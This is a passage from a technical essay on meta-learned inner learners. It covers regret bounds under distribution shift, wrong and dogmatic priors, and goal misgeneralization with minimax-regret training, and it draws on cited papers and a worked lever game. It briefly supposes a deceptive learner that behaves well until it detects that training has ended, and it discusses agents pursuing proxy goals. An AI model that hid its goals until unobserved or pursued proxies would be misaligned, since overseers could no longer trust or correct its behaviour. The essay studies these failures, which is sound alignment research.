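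Let q(θ) be the probability of task θ in deployment, and suppose that no task is more than B times as likely there as in training, so that q(θ) ≤ B × p(θ). Write R_θ(π) for the per-task regret of policy π. Regret is never negative, because no policy can do better on a task than the best policy that knew the task from the start. Replacing each q(θ) with the larger number B × p(θ) can therefore only raise the total:

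Σ_θ q(θ) × R_θ(π) ≤ B × Σ_θ p(θ) × R_θ(π).

If no task is more than B times as common in deployment as in training, expected regret grows at most B-fold. In the ten-pull lever game with p = 0.1, the optimal learner never explores and has an average regret of 0.4 in training. If every deployed task is good, good tasks are ten times as common as in training, so B = 10 and the bound is 4. The learner loses exactly 4 in each good task, so no smaller bound would hold in general.

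The bound can also be far higher than the actual regret. With p = 0.2 the optimal learner explores, so its regret is 0.6 in bad tasks and zero in good ones, an average of 0.48. If every deployed task is good, B = 5 and the bound is 5 × 0.48 = 2.4, but the actual regret is zero.

Nothing in this argument requires the policy to be optimal. Optimality matters because it makes the average regret in training, and with it the bound, as small as possible. But the policy with the smallest bound isn't always the one that loses least in deployment. With p = 0.1, a learner that always tries the uncertain lever has an average regret of 0.54 in training, so its bound for all-good tasks is 5.4. On those tasks it loses nothing, while the optimal learner loses 4. (Training for the smallest worst-case regret, instead of the smallest average, would weigh these policies differently.)

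For a single task, the bound is the average training regret divided by the task's training probability. If the average is 0.4 and the task makes up one in a thousand training trials, the bound is 400. No policy can lose more than 6 in the ten-pull lever game, so this bound is uninformative. At the same average regret, the bound is informative only if B is below 15.

### When the prior is slightly wrong

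Two task distributions can be nearly identical and still have no finite B. Suppose that training draws a task's parameter from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deployment draws it from the same curve centred on 0.1. The ratio of the deployment density to the training density grows without limit in the right-hand tail. A better measure here is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For these curves it is only about 0.04.

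Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, used this distance to bound the cost of a wrong prior. They compared a Bayesian algorithm that has the wrong prior with the same algorithm using the right one. If the priors are a distance ε apart, a trial has T pulls, and the arms' average rewards within a task differ by at most D, the difference in expected total reward is at most

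2nDT²ε.

The number n measures how sharply the algorithm's choices respond to its beliefs. For Thompson sampling, which acts on a single draw from the posterior, n is 1.

The bound grows with the square of the trial length T. Each pull adds at most 2nε to the probability that the two versions of the algorithm behave differently, which makes at most 2nTε over the trial, and if they do, the loss is at most DT. With ε = 0.04 and n = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss after about 12 pulls. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed bandits with very many arms in which the loss does grow with the square of the trial length, so the quadratic growth is unavoidable without further assumptions.

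This theorem does not cover an exactly Bayes-optimal learner, because its choices can change abruptly. In the ten-pull lever game, it switches from never exploring at a prior of 0.130 to always exploring at 0.131, so no finite n describes it. Its reward changes much less abruptly, because exploring and not exploring are worth almost the same near the cut-off.

Every policy's regret lies between 0 and DT, so moving from training to deployment changes its expected regret by at most εDT. A learner that is optimal in training has expected regret there no higher than that of the best policy for deployment. In the move to deployment, the learner's expected regret can rise by at most εDT and the other policy's can fall by at most εDT. The learner's expected regret in deployment is therefore at most 2εDT above that of the best policy, and this bound grows only in proportion to the trial length.

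Suppose training used p = 0.1 and deployment has p = 0.2. Then ε is 0.1 and D is 0.6, so the bound for the optimal learner is 1.2. The learner earns 6 where 6.32 was possible, a loss of 0.32. A Thompson sampler with the wrong prior of 0.1 earns about 6.02, compared with 6.09 if its prior were correct. The sampler loses less from the error than the optimal learner and earns slightly more, because it sometimes tries the uncertain lever whatever its prior.

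Thompson sampling gives up some performance on other problems for this stability. In one experiment, Simchowitz and colleagues used a 20-armed bandit with 16 possible tasks, in which four arms never gave large rewards but could quickly reveal the task. Thompson sampling never pulled those four arms, because none of them was the best arm in any task. An algorithm that looked one step ahead pulled one of them first, and with the correct prior it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling.

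### Histories that training never produces

Suppose a learner trained with p = 0.2 is tested on an uncertain lever that gives a reward of 1 on the first pull and 0 on every later pull. After two pulls, neither a good nor a bad task could have produced its history. Bayes' rule would then divide zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the posterior to be any distribution in this case.

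Training doesn't determine the policy on other tasks either. In every training trial, the uncertain lever's first and latest pulls pay the same amount, so the rules "stay with the uncertain lever if its first pull paid" and "stay if its latest pull paid" are both Bayes-optimal, and outer training favours neither. If the uncertain lever instead pays 1 on the first pull and 0 afterwards, while the other lever pays 0.6 per pull, the two rules give different results. A learner following the first rule stays for all ten pulls and earns 1. A learner following the second switches after the second pull and earns 1 + 0 + 8 × 0.6 = 5.8.

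Most conceivable histories are unconstrained in this way. Each pull can have three results, 0.6 from the steady lever or 1 or 0 from the uncertain one, so there are 29,524 situations in which a player might have to choose a lever. Only 2,036 of them could arise in a good or bad task, and the optimal learner reaches just 19 of these. Bayes' rule identifies the best lever in the remaining 2,017, but the finished policy's training return doesn't depend on what it would choose there. The network may have learned sensible choices for them anyway, because it encountered such situations earlier in training.

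If B is finite, every task that can occur in deployment also occurred in training, so some training task could have produced any history the learner sees. The misleading partners that Shah and colleagues gave the cultural-transmission agent had zero probability in its training, so no finite B applies to them. Including even a few such partners in training would have made B finite, though large.

A policy can still do well on tasks where optimality in training doesn't constrain it. The transformers that learned ridge regression did well on tasks outside their training list. Their success came from the network and the path its training took, and we could not have predicted it from a proof that they were optimal in training.

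### How a prior can become permanent

More time does not always let a learner correct a wrong prior. Simchowitz and colleagues describe the usual view that, over a very long horizon, the prior only needs to give the true task some small probability. In the lever game, this holds if every pull counts equally, because the threshold for exploring falls towards zero as the trial gets longer. It fails if the learner discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner with a prior of 0.1 never tries the uncertain lever, even in an endless trial.

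Traps can prevent a learner from ever revising its prior, even without discounting. Suppose that 50% of the training tasks are traps, 10% are good and 40% are bad. In a trap, one pull of the uncertain lever makes both levers pay 0 for the rest of the trial. Exploring earns nothing in a trap and at most 1 per pull elsewhere, so it averages at most 0.5 per pull, compared with 0.6 from the steady lever. The optimal learner therefore never explores, however long the trial, and pulling the steady lever gives it no evidence about whether it is in a trap.

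If deployment contains no traps, one task in five is good, and exploring would earn an average of 67.5 over 100 pulls. The learner collects only 60. The density-ratio bound still holds, because every remaining task is twice as common as in training and the learner's average regret doubles from 4 to 8. A learner can therefore satisfy the bound while repeating the same mistake indefinitely.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved a much more general version of this. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate. Many priors fit that description, and they asked how much the choice among them matters.

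The choice of prior matters little for prediction, since a different prior of this kind adds only a limited number of errors, but it can completely change how an agent acts. For any policy that a computer could follow, Leike and Hutter assign a high prior probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and pays zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the policy, its observations are equally likely with or without this penalty, so its belief in the penalty never weakens. It will depart from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from continuing.

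They call this a dogmatic prior, and it can make a Bayes-optimal agent behave very badly. An agent rewarded for predicting binary digits can be stuck with a policy that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing. A bandit player can be stuck on any arm with a positive expected reward. The agent learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it never learns what other policies would have earned.

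The construction works for Bayesian reinforcement learners in general if someone can choose the prior freely. Leike and Hutter name one notable exception, environments where no action permanently cuts the agent off from any state, provided that the agent's effective horizon keeps growing. For similar reasons, the problem doesn't arise in the lever game without traps or discounting. The problem also doesn't depend on AIXI's particular set of environments, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets that don't contain the Bayesian mixture itself.

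For any policy and any finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that some prior of this kind makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones. Calling an agent Bayes-optimal without naming its prior therefore rules out no behaviour. Pareto optimality, a weaker standard, doesn't rule out any either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets this standard across all computable environments. For a meta-learned learner, the prior is the task distribution, so "Bayes-optimal" is informative, but only about performance averaged over those tasks.

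Leike and Hutter designed their priors to produce bad behaviour, and they regard the underlying choices as unnatural. Nothing suggests that ordinary training distributions are as extreme. A milder version of the problem could still arise by accident, for example if a designer fills the training set with tasks that severely penalise any departure from a routine.

Extra exploration can free an agent from such a prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example. But exploring loses reward if the threat is real. In the lever game with traps, a Thompson sampler tries the uncertain lever on one pull in ten until it finds out what happens. In a 100-pull trap it earns about 5.4 on average, while the steady lever would have earned 60. Leike and Hutter raise a similar concern that methods that guarantee enough exploration require the agent to take actions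 it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous.

### Does an inner learner eventually solve any task?

A learning algorithm is consistent if it reaches the correct solution to any task when given unlimited data. A frozen inner learner is not guaranteed to be consistent. For example, a learner trained only on the 90% and 10% coins grows more confident in the wrong answer as it is given more flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

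Consistency can even conflict with optimality on the training tasks. The discounted lever player with a prior of 0.1 never solves a good task, although one in ten of its training tasks was good. A consistent learner would have to try the uncertain lever at some point and so earn less on average in training.

The main alternative to a frozen learner is one that keeps adjusting its weights on the new task. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), outer training finds initial weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a task. The update rule is fixed in advance, but Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that, for standard measures of error, a deep enough network with one gradient step can still approximate any learning procedure that ignores the order of its examples.

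That is a theorem about what such learners can represent, and recurrent networks can represent any such procedure too. The theorem doesn't determine which procedure outer training finds, or whether that procedure works on unfamiliar tasks. Finn and Levine tested unfamiliar tasks in experiments, training networks to fit sine curves from five points and then evaluating them on curves with larger amplitudes and different phases. MAML and two methods that adapt by reading the examples did about equally well on familiar curves, but MAML did better on the unfamiliar ones. It also kept improving when it took more gradient steps than in training.

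Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran a similar comparison for reinforcement learners, using tasks that had zero probability in training. They scored each method by its return on a new task, scaled so that 0 matches an untrained network and 1 matches a network trained on that task from scratch.

| Change from training to test | Duan's design, weights frozen | Duan's design, weights updated | MAML |
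|---|---|---|---|
| New goal direction, reward depends on distance | −0.49 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| New goal direction, reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| New target speed for a simulated cheetah | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| From a target speed to running as far as possible | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| From a cheetah's body to an ant's, or the reverse | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The frozen networks mostly failed, and in the first test they did worse than untrained ones. Updating their weights helped in every case. The comparison is uneven, because the frozen networks had only a few episodes to adapt, while those with updated weights trained for 2 to 10 million steps. More episodes might have helped some frozen networks, but probably not one of a related design that was trained on goals to the left and tested on goals to the right. It followed a fixed path to the left and never explored elsewhere.

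MAML failed in the same way when only places near the goal gave reward. It explored only in the direction it knew and received no reward, so its weights never changed. Continued training can correct a prior only if the learner encounters evidence against it. Methods like MAML are considered consistent mainly because gradient descent tends to work in practice, and Xiong and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning usually lacks the theoretical guarantee.

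Continued training also requires someone to notice that the task is unfamiliar, and updating the weights all the time slightly reduced performance on some familiar tasks. It changes the object of study too, because the network's objective may change with its weights.

### What must a robust learner know?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if a learner does well after many changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model. Such a model describes what happens if someone intervenes in the environment, as well as which events tend to occur together.

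We can see the idea behind their proof in a one-pull version of the lever game, where the uncertain lever is the better choice if the chance of a good task is at least 60%. Suppose that turning a dial to "high" makes good tasks more likely, and an observer wants to know how likely. The observer tells the learner that the dial will be on "high" with probability r, and that otherwise the task will be bad. If the learner starts choosing the uncertain lever at r = 0.75, it must put the chance of a good task with the dial on "high" at 0.6/0.75, or 80%. By mixing interventions in this way and finding where the learner's choice changes, an observer can work out the whole causal model.

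If the learner is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model. When the regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it. The theorem has exceptions for finely tuned environments. It requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, and it covers only decisions that don't change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to decisions that do.

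Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model, so an observer could reconstruct one from the other. The network needn't store the model in a recognisable form or use it to choose actions.

The theorem also doesn't imply that optimal training produces such a model. In lever training, the lamp lights exactly when the uncertain lever pays, so a learner can't tell from the data whether cutting the lamp's wire would stop the payments. A learner that copes with a cut wire must have got this right, but it could be optimal in training without doing so. Richens and Everitt make the same point about causal relations that the training data can't identify.

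The theorem also doesn't identify the learner's objective, because it assumes that the observer already knows it. A learner that counted payments in good tasks 2.25 times as much would choose the uncertain lever once the chance of a good task reached 40%. If it changed its choice at r = 0.75, the dial's effect would be 53%, not 80%. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any objective defined over the same environment. A learner could therefore use the knowledge that makes it robust to pursue either the lamp or the payments.

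Later papers examine how far such conclusions extend. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar theorem and a method for recovering a world model from an agent that can pursue many goals. It also proves that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how actions change the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses the same question for robust decisions under uncertainty.

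### Which claims follow from optimality?

A learner's optimality in training supports, to very different degrees, three conclusions a reader might draw: that the learner's behaviour in training is settled, that its losses on other tasks are limited, and that it is robustly aligned.

All perfectly trained learners behave identically on the training tasks, unless two or more actions are equally good after some history that an optimal learner reaches. A nearly optimal network can still behave differently after rare histories, because this reduces its average return only slightly.

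Optimal behaviour in training limits the loss in deployment if deployment only reweights the training tasks, or if the training and deployment distributions are close. This bound holds whatever the learner pursues and whether or not it searches for good actions. Even a perfect deceiver can't exceed it unless it can tell from its history that training is over, in which case deployment does more than reweight the training tasks.

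Optimal behaviour in training doesn't guarantee robust alignment, as the lamp-follower shows. It is Bayes-optimal when p = 0.2 and stays within the bound for every mixture of good and bad tasks. But if the uncertain lever lights the lamp without paying, the lamp-follower loses all 6 that it could have earned, the largest loss possible in the game. Requiring low regret under interventions that separate the lamp from the payments would rule this learner out.

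Robust alignment doesn't guarantee a small loss either. A learner whose only objective is payments, trained with p = 0.1, can earn less than a lamp-follower trained with p = 0.2. If every deployed task is good and the lamp works as it did in training, the first learner never explores and earns 6, while the lamp-follower earns 10.

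## Can training make the intended objective carry over?

Training can make a learner pursue the intended goal in new situations if it includes tasks where pursuing that goal earns more reward than pursuing a proxy. A few such tasks may not be enough, because a learner that fails all of them can still be nearly optimal on average across all training tasks. Training to minimise worst-case regret solves this problem when the learner can see which task it faces. The guarantee is weaker when the learner has to infer the task, as an inner learner does.

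### More varied training

Shah and colleagues describe a case where a modest change to training was enough to make the intended objective carry over. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster runs into a shielded agent, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no reward, so they are worth collecting only while monsters are around.

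The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on those steps loses very little by always preferring shields to apples. In the 200-step test, this agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields. The agent trained on 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

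The 25-step agent had evidence against the wrong goal, since it had received reward for apples but never for shields. But preferring shields reduced its reward so little in 25 steps that training hardly discouraged the preference.

Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in the video game with the coin, an example they took from earlier work by Langosco and colleagues. They mention a proposal to train the cultural-transmission agent with a wider range of partners. But it is hard to know in advance what to vary. In another of their examples, an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was clumsy, "chop faster" and "chop sustainably" required the same improvements, because it couldn't yet chop enough trees for the two goals to conflict. Once it became skilled, it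 cut down nearly everything in most copies of its world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned restraint.

### How rare can the revealing tasks be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which tasks can distinguish a proxy from the intended goal. A task is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on it cannot penalise a learner for pursuing the proxy optimally. A task is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

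In the lever game, a decoy is a task where the uncertain lever lights the lamp but pays 0. The good and bad tasks are non-distinguishing for a learner that follows the lamp. A decoy is C-distinguishing for any C below 6, because a lamp-follower that knew the task would pull the uncertain lever ten times and earn 0 instead of 6.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. It assumes that all returns lie between 0 and 1, that distinguishing tasks make up a share α of training, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the best pursues the proxy in every task. This policy does as well as possible on the non-distinguishing tasks and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average is at most α below the best. If distinguishing tasks make up a share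 β of deployment, the same policy's average return in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

For example, suppose that 1% of training tasks are distinguishing and that training gets within 0.01 of the best average. A learner that pursues the proxy meets that standard even if it earns nothing on the distinguishing tasks. If 90% of deployed tasks are distinguishing with C = 0.5, it loses more than 0.45 on average, out of a maximum of 1.

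The margin can be even smaller in the lever game. If 20% of training tasks are good and one in a thousand is a decoy, the decoys lower the lamp-follower's average return by only 0.0054, from 6.32 to about 6.315. This is because the lamp-follower earns 0 in a decoy, where a learner that follows payments would earn 5.4. If every deployed task is a decoy, the lamp-follower earns 5.4 less per trial than the learner that follows payments.

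Decoys now have positive probability in training, so an exactly optimal learner would leave the uncertain lever in a decoy. The theorem matters because real training is never exactly optimal. It shows that a proxy-following policy can pass the test, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The density-ratio bound is also finite here, but decoys are so rare that it is far too loose to be useful.

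### Training for the smallest worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, minimax expected regret. The policy is trained to minimize its expected regret on the task distribution that an adversary, knowing the policy, would choose to maximize that regret. Against a lamp-follower, the adversary would choose decoys, however rare they were in the original distribution.

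Their second theorem states that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible also has a return within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the tasks available to the adversary. In the main version, the policy can observe which task it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every task and the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose, including the one in deployment.

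Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best return for every distribution must be within ε of the smallest worst-case regret. If the adversary finds only an approximately worst distribution, the guarantee weakens by the amount the adversary falls short. In either case, the guarantee is about the policy's return, so it doesn't show that the network represents the intended goal.

Maximising the worst-case return doesn't have the same effect as minimising the worst-case regret. In the lever game, ten steady pulls earn 6 in every task, and any exploration risks earning less. A learner trained to maximise its worst-case return would therefore never explore, even if almost every task was good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective permits goal misgeneralization when some tasks offer little reward to any policy. When they tested it in mazes where a mouse had to find cheese,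 the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the adversary's mazes, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes.

### When the learner has to infer its task

An inner learner can't observe which task it is in, so it can't be optimal in every task. The paper's appendix extends the second theorem to this case.

In the ten-pull lever game with good tasks, bad tasks and decoys, suppose a learner tries the uncertain lever first with probability x and abandons it the first time it gives no reward. Its expected regret is 4(1 − x) in a good task and 0.6x in a bad task or a decoy. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.87, where both are 0.52. This learner also has an implicit prior, which the adversary in effect chooses. It acts as if the probability of a good task were 0.13, the value at which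 exploring and not exploring are equally good.

The extended theorem compares a policy with the best policy for the deployment distribution that also can't observe the task. If a policy is within ε of the smallest worst-case regret, it loses at most ε + g, where

g = (smallest achievable worst-case regret) − (smallest achievable regret in deployment).

If every deployed task is a decoy, a policy that never explores has no regret, so g is 0.52. The learner with x = 0.87 loses exactly 0.52, while a lamp-follower that always explores loses 6. A lamp-follower that explored less often would still have a worst-case regret of at least 2.4, so training to minimize worst-case regret would rule out lamp-followers.

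That protection can disappear if another task has a large unavoidable regret. In a 100-pull version of the game that also includes traps, where one uncertain pull ends all payments, never exploring gives a regret of 40 in a good task, and exploring at once gives a regret of 60 in a trap. The best compromise is to explore in 40% of trials, for an expected regret of 24 in both kinds of task.

Suppose this learner follows the lamp whenever it explores. In a decoy task it loses 60 in 40% of trials, again an average of 24. The adversary gains nothing by switching to decoys, so this learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret. It still loses an average of 24 per trial if every deployed task is a decoy.

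Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general terms. Once a policy's regret on the deployment tasks is below the unavoidable regret of the worst case, training no longer rewards improvement on those tasks. They suggest refining the objective by adding criteria that apply after the worst case. In the lever game with traps, a rule that then reduced regret in the remaining tasks would remove the lamp-follower, because leaving the uncertain lever when it fails to pay would cut the expected loss in decoys from 24 to 0.24 without raising the regret in any other task.

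### Mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze, each with a mouse as the agent:

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as chests | Ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests |

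They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with none and all as baselines, and tested the agents on distinguishing mazes. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws training mazes from a fixed distribution. They compared it with two methods that approximate the adversary. Prioritised level replay stores mazes on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them. ACCEL also edits these mazes to produce similar ones.

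For the intended objective to carry over, domain randomisation needed about 10% of the training mazes to be distinguishing mazes in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes, but in distinguishing mazes they competently reached the corner or the dish, or gathered surplus keys, instead of pursuing the intended objective.

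The regret-based methods mostly still worked when distinguishing mazes were rarer. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of mazes were distinguishing. When ACCEL used the exact regret, computed by solving each maze, it was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one in 100,000. Designers can rarely compute exact regret for a realistic task, so the practical alternative is to estimate it as the highest return the agent has achieved in a maze minus its current average return there.

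This estimate caused the clearest failure. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely achieves a high return by luck, so the estimate leaves out much of the regret in the mazes that would reveal that the agent is pursuing the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, even agents that had mostly learned the right goal sometimes had blind spots, positions where they failed to collect the cheese.

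Longer ordinary training was only a partial substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of one in a thousand when training ran well past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps still didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. (A regret-based run of a given length took about twice as long to compute, because the method needs extra simulated play to evaluate mazes.)

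These experiments support the first two theorems but don't test the extension to hidden tasks. The agents could see the whole maze, and the researchers had replaced the memory component of a standard network with a memoryless layer. In a memory-based learner, changing how often tasks occur also changes the implicit prior. This can do harm, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment when a curriculum controlled which fruit was correct.

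### Why one goal wins over another

In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the dish more conspicuous than the cheese by repeating its position in six channels of the agent's input. When they used only one channel, every method was fairly robust, even with few distinguishing mazes. The mazes and rewards were the same in both versions, so the way the input presented the dish affected which goal the agent learned.

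Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such influences systematically. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second training stage with a different object. The main analysis covers 108 agents. After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

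Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they mostly did. When the researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Earlier training also mattered, as an agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one.

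Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version, each training stage raises the values of the goal's two features equally until they add up to 1. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross then starts with a value of 0.5 from its colour, so training on red crosses adds only 0.25 to each feature, bringing red to 0.75 and cross to 0.25. Diamond stays at 0.5, so the agent should prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though it trained on crosses more recently.

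The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It describes each agent with ten numbers, w. If φ lists the features of the current goal, training changes w approximately to

w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ,

where the matrix S describes how features affect one another and 1/τ is the value at which training stops. The bracket contains the value that the goal still lacks, which is why an earlier preference for a shared feature leaves less to learn.

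Using a larger set of 298 agents, some trained with a distracting second object, Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 constants, which all agents shared, and tested it on held-out training sequences. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a guess that treated reaching one object, the other, or neither as equally likely. A version that considered only the last training stage scored 0.207, so earlier stages mattered. Their order mattered much less overall, since a version that ignored it scored 0.155. The model also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well after being fitted only to one-stage agents, with a divergence of 0.185 against 0.378 for guessing.

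This is good evidence that goal generalisation can be partly predicted, at least where goals are combinations of visible features. But the study used one network design and one maze game, with a single training run for each sequence, and the agents had no memory. An inner learner's goal might also depend on the order of its training in ways that can't be worked out from the final task distribution. Two learners trained in different orders could both be Bayes-optimal on that distribution and still have different goals.

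### Learners trained to be cautious

Another approach is to change how a learner behaves under uncertainty. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that a Bayes-optimal learner is neutral towards risk because it maximizes only the average return. It is also neutral towards ambiguity, so it acts in a new situation as if the relevant probabilities were known. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that deliberately depart from Bayes-optimality, and reports that agents trained this way became sensitive to risk and ambiguity in basic decision-making experiments.

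Sensitivity to risk can change the learner's choice in the lever game even if it knows the task distribution. With p = 0.2, exploring has a higher average than the steady lever, 6.32 compared with a guaranteed 6, but it yields either 10 or 5.4, with a variance of about 3.4. If training subtracted a tenth of the variance from the average, exploring would be worth 5.98 and the learner would pull the steady lever. This caution doesn't correct a proxy objective, because a learner that follows the lamp can be just as cautious about how often the lamp lights.

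Sensitivity to ambiguity is more relevant. The first time the lamp lit without a payment, a learner might detect the ambiguity and go back to the steady lever. It would then earn 5.4 in a decoy, whether its objective was payments or the lamp. For this to happen, the network must detect that the situation is unfamiliar and treat the steady lever as safe, and training has to produce both responses using familiar tasks.

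Shah and colleagues suggest a related precaution, in which designers could keep several models that all fit the training data and have the system ask a person when the models disagree. In a decoy, a model that follows payments and one that follows the lamp would recommend different levers on the second pull. But if the system acts only when all its models agree, it may ask for help too often to be useful. If it averages them instead, its choice depends on how much prior weight each model gets.

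### What designers have to supply

Minimax regret doesn't require designers to know the proxy in advance, since the adversary can search for it. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on distinguishing tasks once the adversary has identified them. In their experiments, the regret-based methods couldn't find distinguishing mazes when the generator never produced any. ACCEL succeeded then only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Similarly, an adversary in the lever game could use decoys only if the simulator allowed the lamp to light without a payment.

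Some features of the world never vary in training because nobody thinks to vary them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. If it had learned to book restaurants instead of arranging what Alice preferred, its training would not have revealed the difference, and it might keep booking them when she wanted video calls.

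The reward in distinguishing tasks must also be correct. If the designers of the lever game judged success by looking at the lamp, adding decoys would strengthen the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward, and note that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

This requirement is hardest to meet when the proxy is the reward input. To teach a learner to pursue payments instead of the number on the wire, designers would need trials where the number is false but outer training still uses the true payment. The learner would also need a sign that the number was wrong, such as a dark lamp. A simulator can provide such trials because it keeps its own record of what each lever paid. In a real system, the designers may have no better measure of success than the number they give the learner.
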